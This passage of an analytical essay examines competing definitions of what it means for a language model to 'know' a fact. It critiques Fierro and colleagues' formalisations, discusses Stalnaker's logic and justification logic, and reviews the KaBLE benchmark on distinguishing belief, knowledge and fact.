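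Williamson also accepts that knowledge has to be safe, meaning roughly that the knower could not easily have been wrong, but he denies that conditions like these can add up to a definition. When we test a model, a false answer, or one that is right by luck, still refutes Kp. But passing every test on a list would only be evidence for Kp, because no such list defines knowledge. Fierro and colleagues advise against the knowledge bank because it would make knowledge indistinguishable from belief. This is a good reason to avoid the bank, but it doesn't count against Williamson's view.

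### Intellectual virtue

Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that adding conditions to justified true belief would not solve the Gettier problem if a belief could meet them all and still be false. One could always take such a false belief and change the story so that it was true by luck. Suppose a dependable news site mistakenly reports that a museum will be closed on Monday, and a chatbot repeats this. If a burst pipe then closes the museum that Monday, the chatbot's answer is true and well supported, but few people would say the chatbot knew the museum would be closed.

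Her solution was to connect truth with how the belief came about. In her 1999 account, knowledge is belief that arises from acts of intellectual virtue, which succeed because of the virtue and not by accident. Fierro and colleagues require that p be true, that the model believe p, and that its cause for believing p be "motivated only by truthfulness".

A language model may not have any motives, and Zagzebski describes virtues as properties of persons. Early training rewards a model for predicting the next token whether or not the text is true, so probably no current model qualifies if "only" is read literally.

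The wording also admits beliefs that are true by luck. In one of Zagzebski's examples, a judge follows an impeccable procedure, but someone has fabricated the evidence and the accused is innocent. Someone else then secretly swaps the accused for the real killer, and the judge sentences him. The judge's belief that the man in the dock is guilty is true, and the judge cared only about the truth. This belief would satisfy the conditions for a model, but Zagzebski does not count this as an act of virtue, because the judge succeeded by accident.

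Ernest Sosa's version of the theory may fit language models better because it doesn't require a motive. For Sosa, a belief is knowledge if it is true because of the believer's skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this with an archer whose skilful shot is blown off course by one gust of wind and back by another. The arrow hits the target, but not because of the archer's skill. To know something in Sosa's sense, a model would need a mechanism that generally gives right answers to questions of that kind, and its answer would have to be right because of that mechanism.

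Researchers have no standard test for either version, but some exclude answers that look like guesses. Biran and colleagues drop a fact if the model still gets it right without using a critical part of the question. For example, if a model answers "the United States" when asked where an unnamed novel's author was born, the same answer is weak evidence of knowledge when the question includes the title. Fierro and colleagues suggest tracing an answer to its training data and using a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to check whether the model distinguishes reliable from unreliable data. They admit that virtue and justification may coincide once researchers turn them into tests.

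### Correct predictions

Under the last of the five definitions, a model knows p if it believes p and believing p helps it make correct and relevant predictions. Fierro and colleagues' more exact wording requires that the model probably know p, in the true-belief sense, and probably know the relevant propositions it would come to believe because of p. They don't specify whether "probably" refers to repeated runs, different wordings or the share of consequences the model gets right.

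They credit J. L. Austin, citing his 1946 essay "Other Minds", but the connection is loose. The essay is better known for comparing "I know" with "I promise", because saying either gives others a right to rely on the speaker.

Research on editing facts comes closest to this definition. After editing a model to say that the footballer Lionel Messi has joined a new team, researchers can check whether its answers about his league and country of residence also change. Cohen and colleagues, among others, test facts up to two logical steps from the edited one. Fierro and colleagues propose using the same method on unedited models. Relevance could also depend on a task, so a test of legal knowledge would cover the consequences that matter for classifying cases.

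This is a sensible way to avoid logical omniscience, but the result depends heavily on which consequences count as relevant. As with the relevant worlds, evaluators should choose them before seeing the answers. The definition also does little to rule out lucky guesses, because their consequences are true too. A model that guessed Messi's new team correctly could then name the right league and country.

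### Does Llama-3 know that platypuses are mammals?

Fierro and colleagues tested the definitions on one fact, that platypuses are mammals, and one model, Meta's small Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used greedy decoding and gave the model a hidden instruction to aim to be truthful. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but when asked whether mammals lay eggs, it answered no.

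| Definition | Does the model know? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| True belief+ | No | If platypuses lay eggs and mammals do not, platypuses are not mammals |
| Justified true belief | Yes | It gave a correct step-by-step explanation |
| Primitive | No verdict, but trivially yes if stating p is enough | It stated that platypuses are mammals |
| Intellectual virtue | No verdict | Someone would have to trace where the answer came from |
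| Correct predictions | Yes | "Mammals do not lay eggs" is true most of the time |

The "no" for true belief+ depends on reading "mammals do not lay eggs" as a claim about every mammal. People usually mean such sentences as generalizations that allow exceptions, which linguists call generics. "Birds fly" is reasonable to say despite penguins, and "mammals do not lay eggs" can be reasonable despite platypuses and echidnas, the only mammals that lay eggs. If the model gave its answer as a generic, its answers do not contradict one another.

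The model's step-by-step explanation supports that reading, because it describes monotremes, the group that includes the platypus, as "mammals that lay eggs". But when asked what a mammal is, the model listed live birth among the key characteristics, though that list could allow exceptions. Fierro and colleagues could have asked it whether any mammals lay eggs. If it had answered no, it would have contradicted its description of monotremes.

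Fierro and colleagues seem to assume the generic reading when they judge correct predictions. A claim about every mammal cannot be true most of the time, because one exception, such as the platypus, makes it false. So the two definitions give opposite results partly because Fierro and colleagues read the same sentence in two ways.

Suppose the model really believed that no mammal lays eggs. It would then have three beliefs, any two of which imply that the third is false: that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that no mammal lays eggs. By the reasoning that Fierro and colleagues apply to p, the model would not know that platypuses lay eggs either, even though it answered that question correctly.

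The "yes" for justified true belief is also open to doubt. The explanation cited warm blood, fur and milk, which are good reasons to call an animal a mammal. But the model gave this explanation in response to a separate prompt, so it shows only that the model can state good reasons. Its earlier one-line answer may not have rested on them. Ingrid had good evidence too. The explanation also wrongly described the platypus's venomous spur as a characteristic of some reptiles, but its conclusion did not depend on that claim.

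### What philosophers and computer scientists prefer

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 volunteers recruited through mailing lists and university contacts. About 53 identified as philosophers and 38 as computer scientists, and most of the others identified as neither. They read a short story in which a scientist uses forensic and DNA analysis to establish that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, then rated a statement of each definition from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). The table counts 1 and 2 as disagreement and 4 and 5 as agreement.

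| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Primitive | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

The virtue definition was the only one that a majority of both groups supported, though it is among the hardest to test. Computer scientists preferred the true-belief definition to the one based on correct predictions, although Fierro and colleagues think the prediction-based definition better fits current practice in computer science.

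Philosophers and computer scientists differed most over language models. Asked whether models have knowledge now, 11% of philosophers said yes and 54% said no, while 34% of computer scientists said yes and 31% said no. Asked whether models could have knowledge in theory, 24% of philosophers said yes and 33% said no, while 55% of computer scientists said yes and 21% said no. The rest were undecided, found the question unclear or gave some other answer. Fierro and colleagues conclude that models have the potential to know "in some sense", but based on their percentages, only about 34 of the 91 philosophers and computer scientists said models could have knowledge in theory. Only 22% of philosophers and 7% of computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know anything, but that question could cover animals as well as machines.

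With so few volunteers, differences of a few percentage points mean little, and the answers about models "now" describe opinion in 2024 at the latest. The wording of the definitions matters more. To keep the survey short, the statement of true belief left out the requirement to believe everything that follows, so the responses don't measure opinion of belief+. The statement about predictions used the word "useful", which some respondents may have taken to mean that all knowledge must serve a practical goal. The 84% of philosophers who rejected knowledge as a primitive were rating the knowledge-bank version, not Williamson's. The *Hamlet* story also involved no luck, although these definitions differ most in how they treat luck.

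### Knowledge as ability

In *From task structures to world models* (2023), cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and philosopher L. A. Paul grant language models "instrumental knowledge", which they define by a set of abilities. They contrast it with the "worldly" knowledge that people have and ask how far instrumental knowledge includes structured models of the world.

The relevant ability is to produce appropriate text in a particular domain, such as summarizing articles or doing arithmetic. Yildirim and Paul take success at such a task as evidence that the model has inferred the task's structure. That structure may reflect real things and their causes, in which case instrumental knowledge might develop into something more like worldly knowledge.

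In their 2024 reply, *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson object that ascribing instrumental knowledge to language models treats tools as agents. A map does not know the way home, and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic. Anyone who thinks that only agents can know, and that models are not agents, will reject every definition discussed here, not just instrumental knowledge. Accepting the computer scientists' notion, on which even a thermostat knows things, already means accepting that knowledge does not require agency.

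Goddu and colleagues' argument about causes is more relevant. Someone who repeatedly saw green, yellow and red light on a wall could predict the next colour without realizing that the light comes from a traffic signal outside, or knowing what would change the pattern. Goddu and colleagues hold that no amount of prediction can provide that kind of understanding, which people develop by acting and seeing what happens. They add that psychologists already use "instrumental knowledge" for what animals learn from the results of their own actions, which is nearly the opposite of what Yildirim and Paul mean by it.

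The example is convincing for a system that has observed only coloured lights, but text includes many reports of what happened when someone changed something. A model that runs a program and receives the error message also gets information about the effects of its own output. So the conclusion that no model could learn about causes seems too strong, though success at a task is weak evidence that a particular model has learned about them.

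Instrumental knowledge makes Kp hard to establish because it applies to tasks rather than to individual propositions. A model can be good at summarizing medical articles and still be wrong about the dose of a particular drug.

### Tacit knowledge

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, the philosopher Céline Budding (2025) argues that some models have tacit knowledge, a notion she takes from Martin Davies (1990). Tacit knowledge of a rule requires an internal structure that causes the behaviour, although nobody wrote the rule into the system. By contrast, a system has explicit knowledge if it looks up stored statements, as the expert system Cyc does, and it merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour happens to match the rule. For example, a network that correctly labels pictures of cats and dogs might conform equally well to "pointy ears mean cat" and "slit pupils mean cat", and its answers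 alone may not reveal which feature it uses.

Budding illustrates Davies's three conditions with a small network that reads sentences about tourist sights and outputs "Paris" or "Berlin".

- Semantic description: the inputs and outputs have to mean something. Sentences and city names do.
- Causal systematicity: a single internal mechanism has to handle all the inputs that express the same fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. A network that had memorized each sentence separately would fail, even if it gave the same answers.
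- Syntactic structure: inputs about the same thing have to share some property that sets off the shared mechanism.

Davies thought that neural networks could not meet the last condition, because the pattern of activity for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding relaxes this condition. Inputs with similar meanings have similar vectors in a language model, and she argues that this similarity is enough to send them through the same mechanism.

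Budding's evidence for causal systematicity comes from Meng and colleagues, who worked out in 2022 where a model seems to store facts. They corrupted the model's activations until it gave wrong answers, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought the right answer back. This pointed to certain middle layers. When they changed the weights there so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its answers to paraphrases also changed, while unrelated answers mostly stayed the same. Neither result was perfect, but one would expect this pattern if a single mechanism handled all the wordings. She notes that the evidence concerns an early model, GPT-J.

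She also reports that Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits in other places worked about as well, so a successful edit does not show where the original fact was stored. It may not even show that the wordings originally shared a mechanism. Changing the model's response to "Eiffel Tower" could create a common cause for all the sentences that contain the name, where there were several before.

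An older objection is that tacit knowledge isn't knowledge. People are often unaware of it and can use it only for narrow purposes, so it may not involve belief. Budding leaves this question open. Some philosophers deny that knowledge requires belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Colin Radford's case of Albert, who correctly answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603 but thinks he is guessing. Albert learned such dates and never forgot them, so he gets many similar questions right. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it, but other philosophers dispute this.

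A bigger problem with defining K as tacit knowledge is that Budding's conditions don't require p to be true. After the edit, the model had a mechanism that made it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome across many wordings. If the original mechanism counted as tacit knowledge that the tower is in Paris, the new one should count as tacit knowledge that it is in Rome. Without a separate truth requirement, the conditions describe something closer to belief than to knowledge.

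### Choosing for a purpose

Edward Craig suggested in 1990 that people use the concept of knowledge to pick out reliable informants. Someone who wants to rely on a model's answer about p needs p to be true and the model to be reliable on such questions. They also need the model to be right about the consequences of p that they are likely to ask about, though not all of them. None of the definitions combines exactly these conditions, so a tester with this purpose would have to combine parts of several. An engineer who wants to correct a fact inside a model would find the definition of tacit knowledge more useful, because it concerns what causes the model's answers.

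| Definition | Must p be true? | Must the model believe p? | Which consequences of p must it believe? | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True belief+ | Yes | Yes | All | It believes nothing that implies that p is false |
| Justified true belief | Yes | Yes | None | Someone can find a rationale for the belief |
| Primitive, as a knowledge bank | No | No separate condition | None stated | The bank includes p |
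| Primitive, in Williamson's own view | Yes | Not an ingredient of knowledge | None stated | The belief is safe, but no list of conditions defines knowledge |
| Intellectual virtue | Yes | Yes | None | Only truthfulness motivates the belief |
| Correct predictions | Probably | Probably | Relevant ones, probably | Believing p helps with correct predictions |
| Instrumental knowledge | No condition on a single p | No | None | The model succeeds at a kind of task |
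| Tacit knowledge | No | No | None | One internal mechanism handles all wordings of p |

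## Writing the definition as a formula and checking it

Writing a definition as a formula and working out what follows can reveal mistakes that are easy to miss in words. In an appendix, Fierro and colleagues turn each of their five definitions into formulas, starting from S4. Some of the formulas don't match the definitions in the main text, and others have unacceptable consequences.

The table uses K for knowledge, where the papers use a box or a dagger, and B for belief, where they use a diamond. It leaves out the subscripts that mark different kinds of knowledge. The symbol ∧ means "and", ⊥ stands for a contradiction, t:p means t is a reason for p, and P is a probability.

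| Definition | Formulas |
|---|---|
| True belief+ | Kp → Bp; Kp → B+p; B+p → ((p → q) → B+q); ¬B⊥ |
| Justified true belief | Kp → t:p |
| Primitive | K(p → q) → (Kp → Kq); ¬K⊥ |
| Intellectual virtue | Kp → t:p |
| Correct predictions | Kp → Bp ∧ P(Bq, given p → q) > 0.95 |

### Belief as a diamond

In modal logic, a diamond normally abbreviates "not box not". If the box stands for knowledge, ◇p would mean that the agent does not know that p is false (¬K¬p), so p is true in at least one accessible world. Fierro and colleagues list the diamond among their symbols but do not say whether they intend this meaning.

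If belief in p is defined as ◇p, meaning that the agent does not know ¬p, then the principle that knowledge implies belief adds nothing to the truth axiom. Suppose Kp. By the truth axiom, p is true. If the agent also knew ¬p, then ¬p would be true as well, which is impossible. So the agent does not know ¬p, and ◇p holds.

The argument relies only on p being true, so it also proves that the agent "believes" every truth, including those it has never considered. An agent with no information about p cannot rule out p or ¬p, so it "believes" both. Zoe, who could hear the hen but not the silent dog, would believe that there was a dog in the yard and that there wasn't. The consistency formula, ¬◇⊥, does not rule this out. Her two beliefs are true in different accessible worlds, and since no world makes a contradiction true, the formula holds whatever she believes.

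The simplest fix is to give belief its own operator and its own arrows. Fierro and colleagues probably intended this, since they define belief in the main text as high confidence. Kp → Bp then becomes an assumption that someone who agrees with Radford about Albert and the date of Queen Elizabeth's death could reject.

### A closure principle that makes the model omniscient

A separate operator does not fix the closure principle for belief+, B+p → ((p → q) → B+q). In standard logic, p → q is a "material conditional", which is false only when p is true and q is false. It is therefore true whenever q is true, even if p and q are unrelated.

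Suppose a model believes+ that Canberra is the capital of Australia (p), and let q be any true statement, such as one giving the exact number of sheep in New Zealand this morning.

1. B+p. (Assumption)
2. q. (Assumption)
3. p → q. (From 2, because a conditional with a true second part is true)
4. B+p → ((p → q) → B+q). (The closure principle)
5. B+q. (From 1, 3 and 4)

A model that believes+ anything therefore believes+ every truth. Now suppose that it also believes+ some falsehood, r.

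6. B+r. (Assumption)
7. ¬r. (Assumption)
8. r → ⊥. (From 7, because a conditional with a false first part is true)
9. B+⊥. (From 6, 8 and the closure principle)
10. B⊥. (From 9, because belief+ includes belief)
11. ¬B⊥. (The consistency principle, which contradicts 10)

So if the model believes+ anything, it believes+ every truth and nothing false. In a footnote, Fierro and colleagues define knowledge as truth plus belief+, so such a model would also know every truth. The ordinary closure axiom avoids this because it requires the agent to know the conditional, K(p → q), while the formula for belief+ only requires the conditional to be true.

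Their main text already includes the missing condition, that q follows logically from p. The corrected rule is that if q follows logically from p, then B+p → B+q. The number of sheep does not follow from the location of the capital, so the derivation fails. We can prove this rule from their definition in words. Suppose a model believes+ p, and q follows from p. Whatever follows from q also follows from p, so the model believes it. If the model believed something that implied ¬q, that belief would also imply ¬p, which belief+ in p excludes. So the model believes+ q.

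One drawback of the repair is logical omniscience, though there are ways to limit this, which matter when testing consequences. Another is that the rule applies to only one belief at a time. A model could believe+ that Canberra is the capital, and believe+ that if Canberra is the capital then Sydney is not, without believing that Sydney is not. It could even believe+ that Sydney is the capital, because no two of these three beliefs contradict each other.

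This affects the verdict on Llama-3 and the platypus. Fierro and colleagues treat "Platypuses lay eggs and mammals do not" as a single belief, which implies that platypuses are not mammals. But the model gave the two halves in separate answers, and neither half alone implies that conclusion. Their verdict therefore requires a further rule that whoever believes two statements also believes their conjunction. That rule is doubtful if belief means high confidence, because two statements that are each 0.9 probable may have only a 0.8 probability of both being true.

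### Reasons and primitive knowledge

The formulas for justified true belief and intellectual virtue are identical apart from a subscript. Fierro and colleagues say that the two should be interpreted slightly differently but do not explain how. They also do not explain t, so it is unclear whether one reason has to support everything the model knows or each piece of knowledge can have its own. Neither formula includes belief, although both definitions in words require it.

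For primitive knowledge, they propose only closure and consistency. They label the closure formula T, which is usually the name of the truth axiom. Without the truth axiom, any belief that obeys KD45 would count as knowledge. Zoe would "know" that there was a hen in the empty yard when her neighbour played the recording. Adding the truth axiom, Kp → p, would exclude this case, and knowledge could remain primitive, because an axiom about K does not define K in other terms.

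### What the probability measures

The formula for correct predictions means that if the model knows p, then it believes p, and the probability that it believes q, given p → q, is above a threshold such as 0.95. Fierro and colleagues don't specify what the probability ranges over. Suppose a tester lists 100 consequences of p, and in every run the model gets the same 96 right and the same 4 wrong. If the probability is the share of the list that the model gets right, it is 0.96 and the model passes. If it has to be above 0.95 for each consequence over repeated runs, the model fails, because it is zero for four of them.

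The material conditional causes trouble here as well. When p is true, p → q is true exactly when q is true. If the probability is a share of a list of statements, the formula then gives the share of true statements that the model believes, whichever true statement p is. Suppose a list contains 600 true statements and the model believes 540 of them. The probability is 0.9 for every true p, so gaps in the model's beliefs about football would keep it from counting as knowing that platypuses are mammals.

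The formula also reverses part of the definition. In the main text, Fierro and colleagues require that whatever the model would come to believe because of p be true, whereas in the formula they require the model to believe whatever p implies. If a model wrongly concluded from Messi's new team that he lived in a particular city, it would violate only the definition in the main text.

Finally, the arrow after Kp runs one way, as it does in the formulas for justification and virtue, so a model that fails the condition does not know p, but one that passes may not know p either. The formula is true of anything that does not know p, such as a rock, because a conditional with a false first part is true. A definition needs ↔, meaning "if and only if". If C is a list of relevant logical consequences of p, chosen in advance, a better version is Kp ↔ p ∧ Bp ∧ (the model believes more than 95% of C).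 To match the main text more closely, a tester would also check whether the other conclusions the model draws from p are true.

### Stalnaker's logic of knowledge and belief

We can define belief by putting a K after the diamond, so that "the agent believes p" is written ◇Kp. In *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, Stalnaker (2006) keeps S4 for knowledge and adds five axioms about belief.

- Bp → ¬B¬p: beliefs are consistent.
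- Bp → KBp: whoever believes p knows that they believe it.
- ¬Bp → K¬Bp: whoever does not believe p knows that they do not.
- Kp → Bp: knowledge implies belief.
- Bp → BKp: whoever believes p believes that they know it.

The last axiom fits only a strong notion of belief, which Stalnaker calls subjective certainty. Someone who thinks a shop is open but isn't sure does not believe it in this sense. A model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.8 and Sydney 0.2 might believe that Canberra is the capital if belief requires only high confidence, but not if it requires subjective certainty.

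These axioms imply Bp ↔ ¬K¬Kp, meaning that an agent believes p exactly when it does not know that it does not know p. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* gives a short proof. If the agent believes p, then by the last axiom it believes Kp. By consistency, it does not believe ¬Kp, and since knowledge implies belief, it does not know ¬Kp. For the other direction, if the agent does not believe p, then by the third axiom it knows that it does not believe p. It also knows that if it does not believe p, it does not know p, so by closure it knows that it does not know p.

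An agent with no information about p now has no belief about p. It does not know p in any world it considers possible, so it knows that it does not know p. The logic also allows false beliefs and true beliefs that are not knowledge. One example is the chatbot that repeats a news site's report that a museum will close on Monday. Suppose that when the report is correct, worlds with a mistaken report are too remote to be accessible, but when it is mistaken, the chatbot cannot rule out any of the three worlds in the table.

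| World | Museum closed (p) | Accessible worlds | Kp | Bp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal: the report is correct | yes | normal | yes | yes |
| Burst pipe: the report is mistaken, but a pipe bursts | yes | all three | no | yes |
| Open: the report is mistaken and the museum opens | no | all three | no | yes |

The chatbot believes p in every world because it can always reach the normal world, where it knows p. In the burst-pipe world its belief is true, but the chatbot does not know p because it cannot rule out the open world. This fits Stalnaker's description of belief as what would be knowledge if conditions were normal, in *Knowledge and Conditionals* (2019), a collection that reprints the paper.

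The axioms about belief also change the logic of knowledge. Replacing B with ¬K¬K in the consistency axiom gives ¬K¬Kp → K¬K¬p, which S4 alone does not prove. Adding this formula to S4 gives a stronger logic called S4.2, so a tester who accepts all of Stalnaker's axioms also accepts S4.2 for knowledge.

Whether belief is equivalent to ¬K¬Kp depends on how well the agent knows its own beliefs. When Zoe drew no conclusion from silence and the yard was empty, she could not rule out that she knew there was a hen. Under the formula, she would therefore believe there was a hen even though she heard nothing. Stalnaker's third axiom excludes this case because it requires Zoe to know that she has no such belief. A language model may not know its own beliefs this well, so measuring them directly is safer than calculating them from what it knows.

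If we give up positive introspection for knowledge, the logic of belief depends on what else we assume. According to *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection*, belief still obeys KD45 if we keep Stalnaker's five axioms. But if we only define belief as ¬K¬Kp and require it to be consistent, an agent can believe p and believe q without believing p ∧ q.

In *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief*, Bjorndahl and Özgün (2017) object that the last two axioms seem plausible together only because "knowledge" shifts its meaning. If knowing p requires having evidence that guarantees p, it is reasonable that knowledge implies belief, but one can be certain of p without being certain that one has such evidence. If knowing p requires only that such evidence exists, being certain of p may well involve being certain that the evidence exists. But knowledge would then not imply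 belief, because evidence can exist that nobody has found. They solve the problem by adding a third operator for what an agent could come to know. The distinction is useful for a chatbot that can search the web, because its prompt may not yet contain evidence that a search would find.

### Justification logic

Stalnaker's logic has no symbol for the reasons behind a belief. Justification logic, which began with Sergei Artemov's work on mathematical proofs in the 1990s, replaces the single operator K with expressions of the form t:p, meaning that t is a reason for p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic* (2011) contrasts the possible-worlds rule, which requires p to be true in all accessible worlds, with justification logic, which requires some suitable reason for p.

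A reason can be a constant or a variable. A constant stands for the justification of something commonly accepted, such as a logical axiom, while a variable stands for an unspecified reason. Two operations build larger reasons from smaller ones.

- Application: s:(p → q) → (t:p → [s·t]:q). If s is a reason for p → q, and t is a reason for p, then s applied to t is a reason for q.
- Sum: s:p → [s+t]:p. If s is a reason for p, then s and t together are still a reason for p, just as two volumes of an encyclopedia support whatever either volume supports.

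The application rule is the closure axiom with the reasons made explicit. The encyclopedia shows why this helps with an example from Alvin Goldman and Saul Kripke. A driver passes through an area that, unknown to him, is full of fake barns, none of them red, and he sees a real red barn. He doesn't seem to know that it is a barn, because most things there that look like barns are fakes. But he seems to know that it is a red barn, because no fake is red. "It is a red barn" implies "it is a barn", so closure appears to fail.

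Let b be "it is a barn" and r be "it is red".

1. u:b. The barn-like shape, u, is a reason to believe b, but this belief is not knowledge.
2. v:(b ∧ r). The sight of a red barn, v, is a reason to believe b ∧ r, and this belief is knowledge.
3. a:((b ∧ r) → b). Logic gives a reason, a, for the conditional.
4. [a·v]:b. This follows from 2 and 3 by application.

Reason a·v gives the driver knowledge that it is a barn, but reason u does not, so closure holds. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Justification Logic* point out that using separate operators to label one case "knowledge" and the other "belief" would hide the difference, which lies in the reasons.

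A language model can have two reasons for the same answer too. Suppose a model favours Alvarez as the winner of the mayoral election because its training data included early polls, and its prompt contains a reliable article reporting that she won with 54% of the vote. The article gives it a reason for "Alvarez won with 54%", and hence, by application, for "Alvarez won". The model knows who won if its answer rests on the article, but its answer is still a good guess if it would ignore the article and answer from the polls. A tester can check which reason the answer rests on by changing the winner in the article and seeing whether the answer changes.

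Justification logic also distinguishes statements that are true in exactly the same worlds. A proof that 0 = 0 is not a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, although both statements are true in every world. Some versions add an operation, written "!", to match positive introspection. If t is a reason for p, then !t is a reason for "t is a reason for p".

The logic does not define what makes a reason good, and in its basic version t:p does not imply that p is true. So Kp → t:p has little content until someone specifies which reasons count. A fuller version of justified true belief would require that p is true, that the model believes p for reason t, and that t is a reason of an approved kind. Gettier's cases would still be a problem, because Smith has a decent reason for a belief that is true by coincidence.

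### True belief satisfies S4

If we define knowledge as true belief, writing Kp as p ∧ Bp, then knowledge satisfies every axiom of S4 as long as belief obeys KD45.

- Truth: if p is true and the agent believes p, then p is true.
- Closure: suppose K(p → q) and Kp. Then p → q and p are both true, so q is true. The agent believes both, so by closure for belief it believes q. Hence Kq.
- Positive introspection: suppose Kp, so p is true and Bp. By positive introspection for belief, the agent also believes Bp. Closure lets it combine the two beliefs, so it believes p ∧ Bp, which is Kp. Since Kp is true and the agent believes it, KKp.

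S4 also requires the agent to know every logical truth. Logical truths are true, and an agent that obeys KD45 believes them all.

Negative introspection fails when the agent has a false belief. If p is false but Bp is true, then ¬Kp is true. As in the argument for positive introspection, the agent believes p ∧ Bp, so it believes that it knows p. By consistency, it does not believe ¬Kp, so K¬Kp is false even though ¬Kp is true.

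Negative introspection fails under this definition only when the agent has a false belief. If the agent does not believe p, it believes that it doesn't believe p, so it correctly believes that it doesn't know p. Adding negative introspection to the definition would therefore rule out every false belief and make knowledge and belief the same.

In *Defining Knowledge in Terms of Belief*, Halpern, Samet and Segev (2009) identify the exact logic of true belief as S4.4, which adds the axiom p → (¬Kp → K¬Kp) to S4. The axiom means that if p is true and the agent does not know p, then the agent knows that it does not know p. They conclude that S4 and similar logics do not capture what separates knowledge from a belief that happens to be true. They also prove that S5 knowledge cannot be defined from belief and a separate justification operator unless some axiom links the two.

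The extra axiom of S4.4 fails in the burst-pipe world, where the museum is closed and the chatbot neither knows this nor knows that it doesn't know. The axiom therefore separates true belief from a stricter kind of knowledge. But a tester could use it only after deciding, on other grounds, that the chatbot did not know the museum would be closed, and someone who defines knowledge as true belief would say that it did know.

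Passing S4 therefore cannot show which definition of knowledge a model meets. True belief passes, and so does the information in a thermostat's switch, which satisfies all of S5. Even the broken formula for belief+ passes if the model believes+ anything, because the formula then makes Kp equivalent to p, and replacing every Kp with p makes each axiom of S5 trivially true.

### What T, S4 and S5 commit a tester to

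A tester who adopts T has to check that p is true before claiming Kp, and has to accept closure. If a model seems to know p and p → q but not q, then either it did not know one of the first two, or the test missed its knowledge of q. Stalnaker describes two ways to understand this idealization. The theory may be about ideal knowers with superhuman logical ability, or it may be about ordinary knowers, with "knowledge" covering whatever information is implicit in what they know. Only the second reading fits existing models, and under it a model can know q and still answer a question about q incorrectly, since it may never work q out.

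S4 adds that a model that knows p also knows that it knows p, and so on. Suppose that a model answers a question correctly in every wording and passes every other test for Kp, but is wrong about whether it knows the answer. Under T, the tester can report that the model knows p but doesn't know that it knows p. Under S4, the tester has to withdraw Kp or conclude that one of the tests is faulty. T is therefore the better starting point for testing whether models know what they know, because S4 rules out in advance that a model could know p without knowing that it does.

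S5 adds negative introspection. A model with consistent beliefs can satisfy this only if it never mistakes a falsehood for something it knows. If it were certain that Sydney was the capital of Australia, and certain that it knew this, its beliefs would be contradictory, by the same reasoning as with Zoe and the recording. Stalnaker says S5 requires rational agents to be "immune to error". Language models make confident errors, so S5 makes sense for them only as a logic of the information in a system's state.

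## Separating what a model knows from how it reasons about knowledge

Many published tests of language models consist of questions about knowledge, such as whether James knows something if he only guessed it. The scores don't show whether T or S4 holds of the model itself, because those axioms, as applied here, are claims about what the model knows, while the questions are about what James knows. Nor does a high or low score show how many facts the model knows.

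Let Jp mean that James knows that p, and keep K for the model. The truth axiom for the model is Kp → p. A question about James can at most test whether the model knows that if James knows p, then p is true, which is written K(Jp → p). The thermostat's switch satisfied Kp → p, although no thermostat can answer a question about James. An ideal knower would also know that Jp → p, since this is an axiom, so a wrong answer shows that the model is not ideal, just as a mistake in arithmetic would.

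### The KaBLE benchmark

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, introduced a set of 13,000 questions called KaBLE, short for "Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation". They began with 1,000 sentences on ten subjects, such as history and medicine. Half are true statements checked against sources such as Britannica and NASA, and half are versions with a detail changed to make them false. Each sentence appears in 13 kinds of question, including these:

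| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Is it true that p? | Yes if p is true, no if it is false |
| I know that p. Is it true that p? | Yes if p is true, no if it is false |
| I believe that p. Is it true that p? | Yes if p is true, no if it is false |
| I believe that p. Do I believe that p? | Yes |
| James believes that p. Does James believe that p? | Yes |

The answers rest on the principles that knowledge requires truth, that belief does not, and that people who say what they believe have settled what they believe. Other questions nest one person's knowledge inside another's, as in "James knows that Mary knows that p". If that sentence is true, then by the truth axiom Mary knows that p, and so p is true. If James also knows that knowledge requires truth, then by closure he knows that p too.

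The preprint covered 15 models, and the 2025 journal version covered 24, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, which newer models have since overtaken. According to Nature Asia's press release *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), which shares the journal article's title, the newer models in the study correctly judged 91.1% of true statements and 91.5% of false ones. But they were 34.3% less likely to confirm a user's false belief than a true one. Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* that GPT-4o confirmed 98.2% of true beliefs and 64.4% of false ones, while DeepSeek R1 confirmed over 90% of true beliefs and 14.4% of false ones.

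The models did much better when the believer was someone other than the user. The newer ones correctly attributed false beliefs to people such as James and Mary 95% of the time, but to the user only 62.6% of the time. Small changes in wording also affected accuracy. When the question became "Do I really believe that p?", the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B on false beliefs fell from 94.2% to 63.6%.

James Zou, the study's senior author, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). If he tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, and then asks what fraction he believes they use, it explains that the idea is a myth. In the same interview he says the strength of current systems is "that they know a lot of facts". These remarks are consistent. If anything, the errors are evidence of factual knowledge, since a model that could not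 tell true claims from false ones would not be expected to confirm true beliefs more often than false ones.

A high score on confirming beliefs doesn't show whether a model knows the facts either. The correct answer is always yes, so a program that printed "yes" every time would score 100% without knowing any facts. This sort of bias is common. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably". Only nine beat a random baseline, and the study found strong evidence that models were giving a habitual answer instead of drawing the inference.

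### Is it a failure to understand belief?

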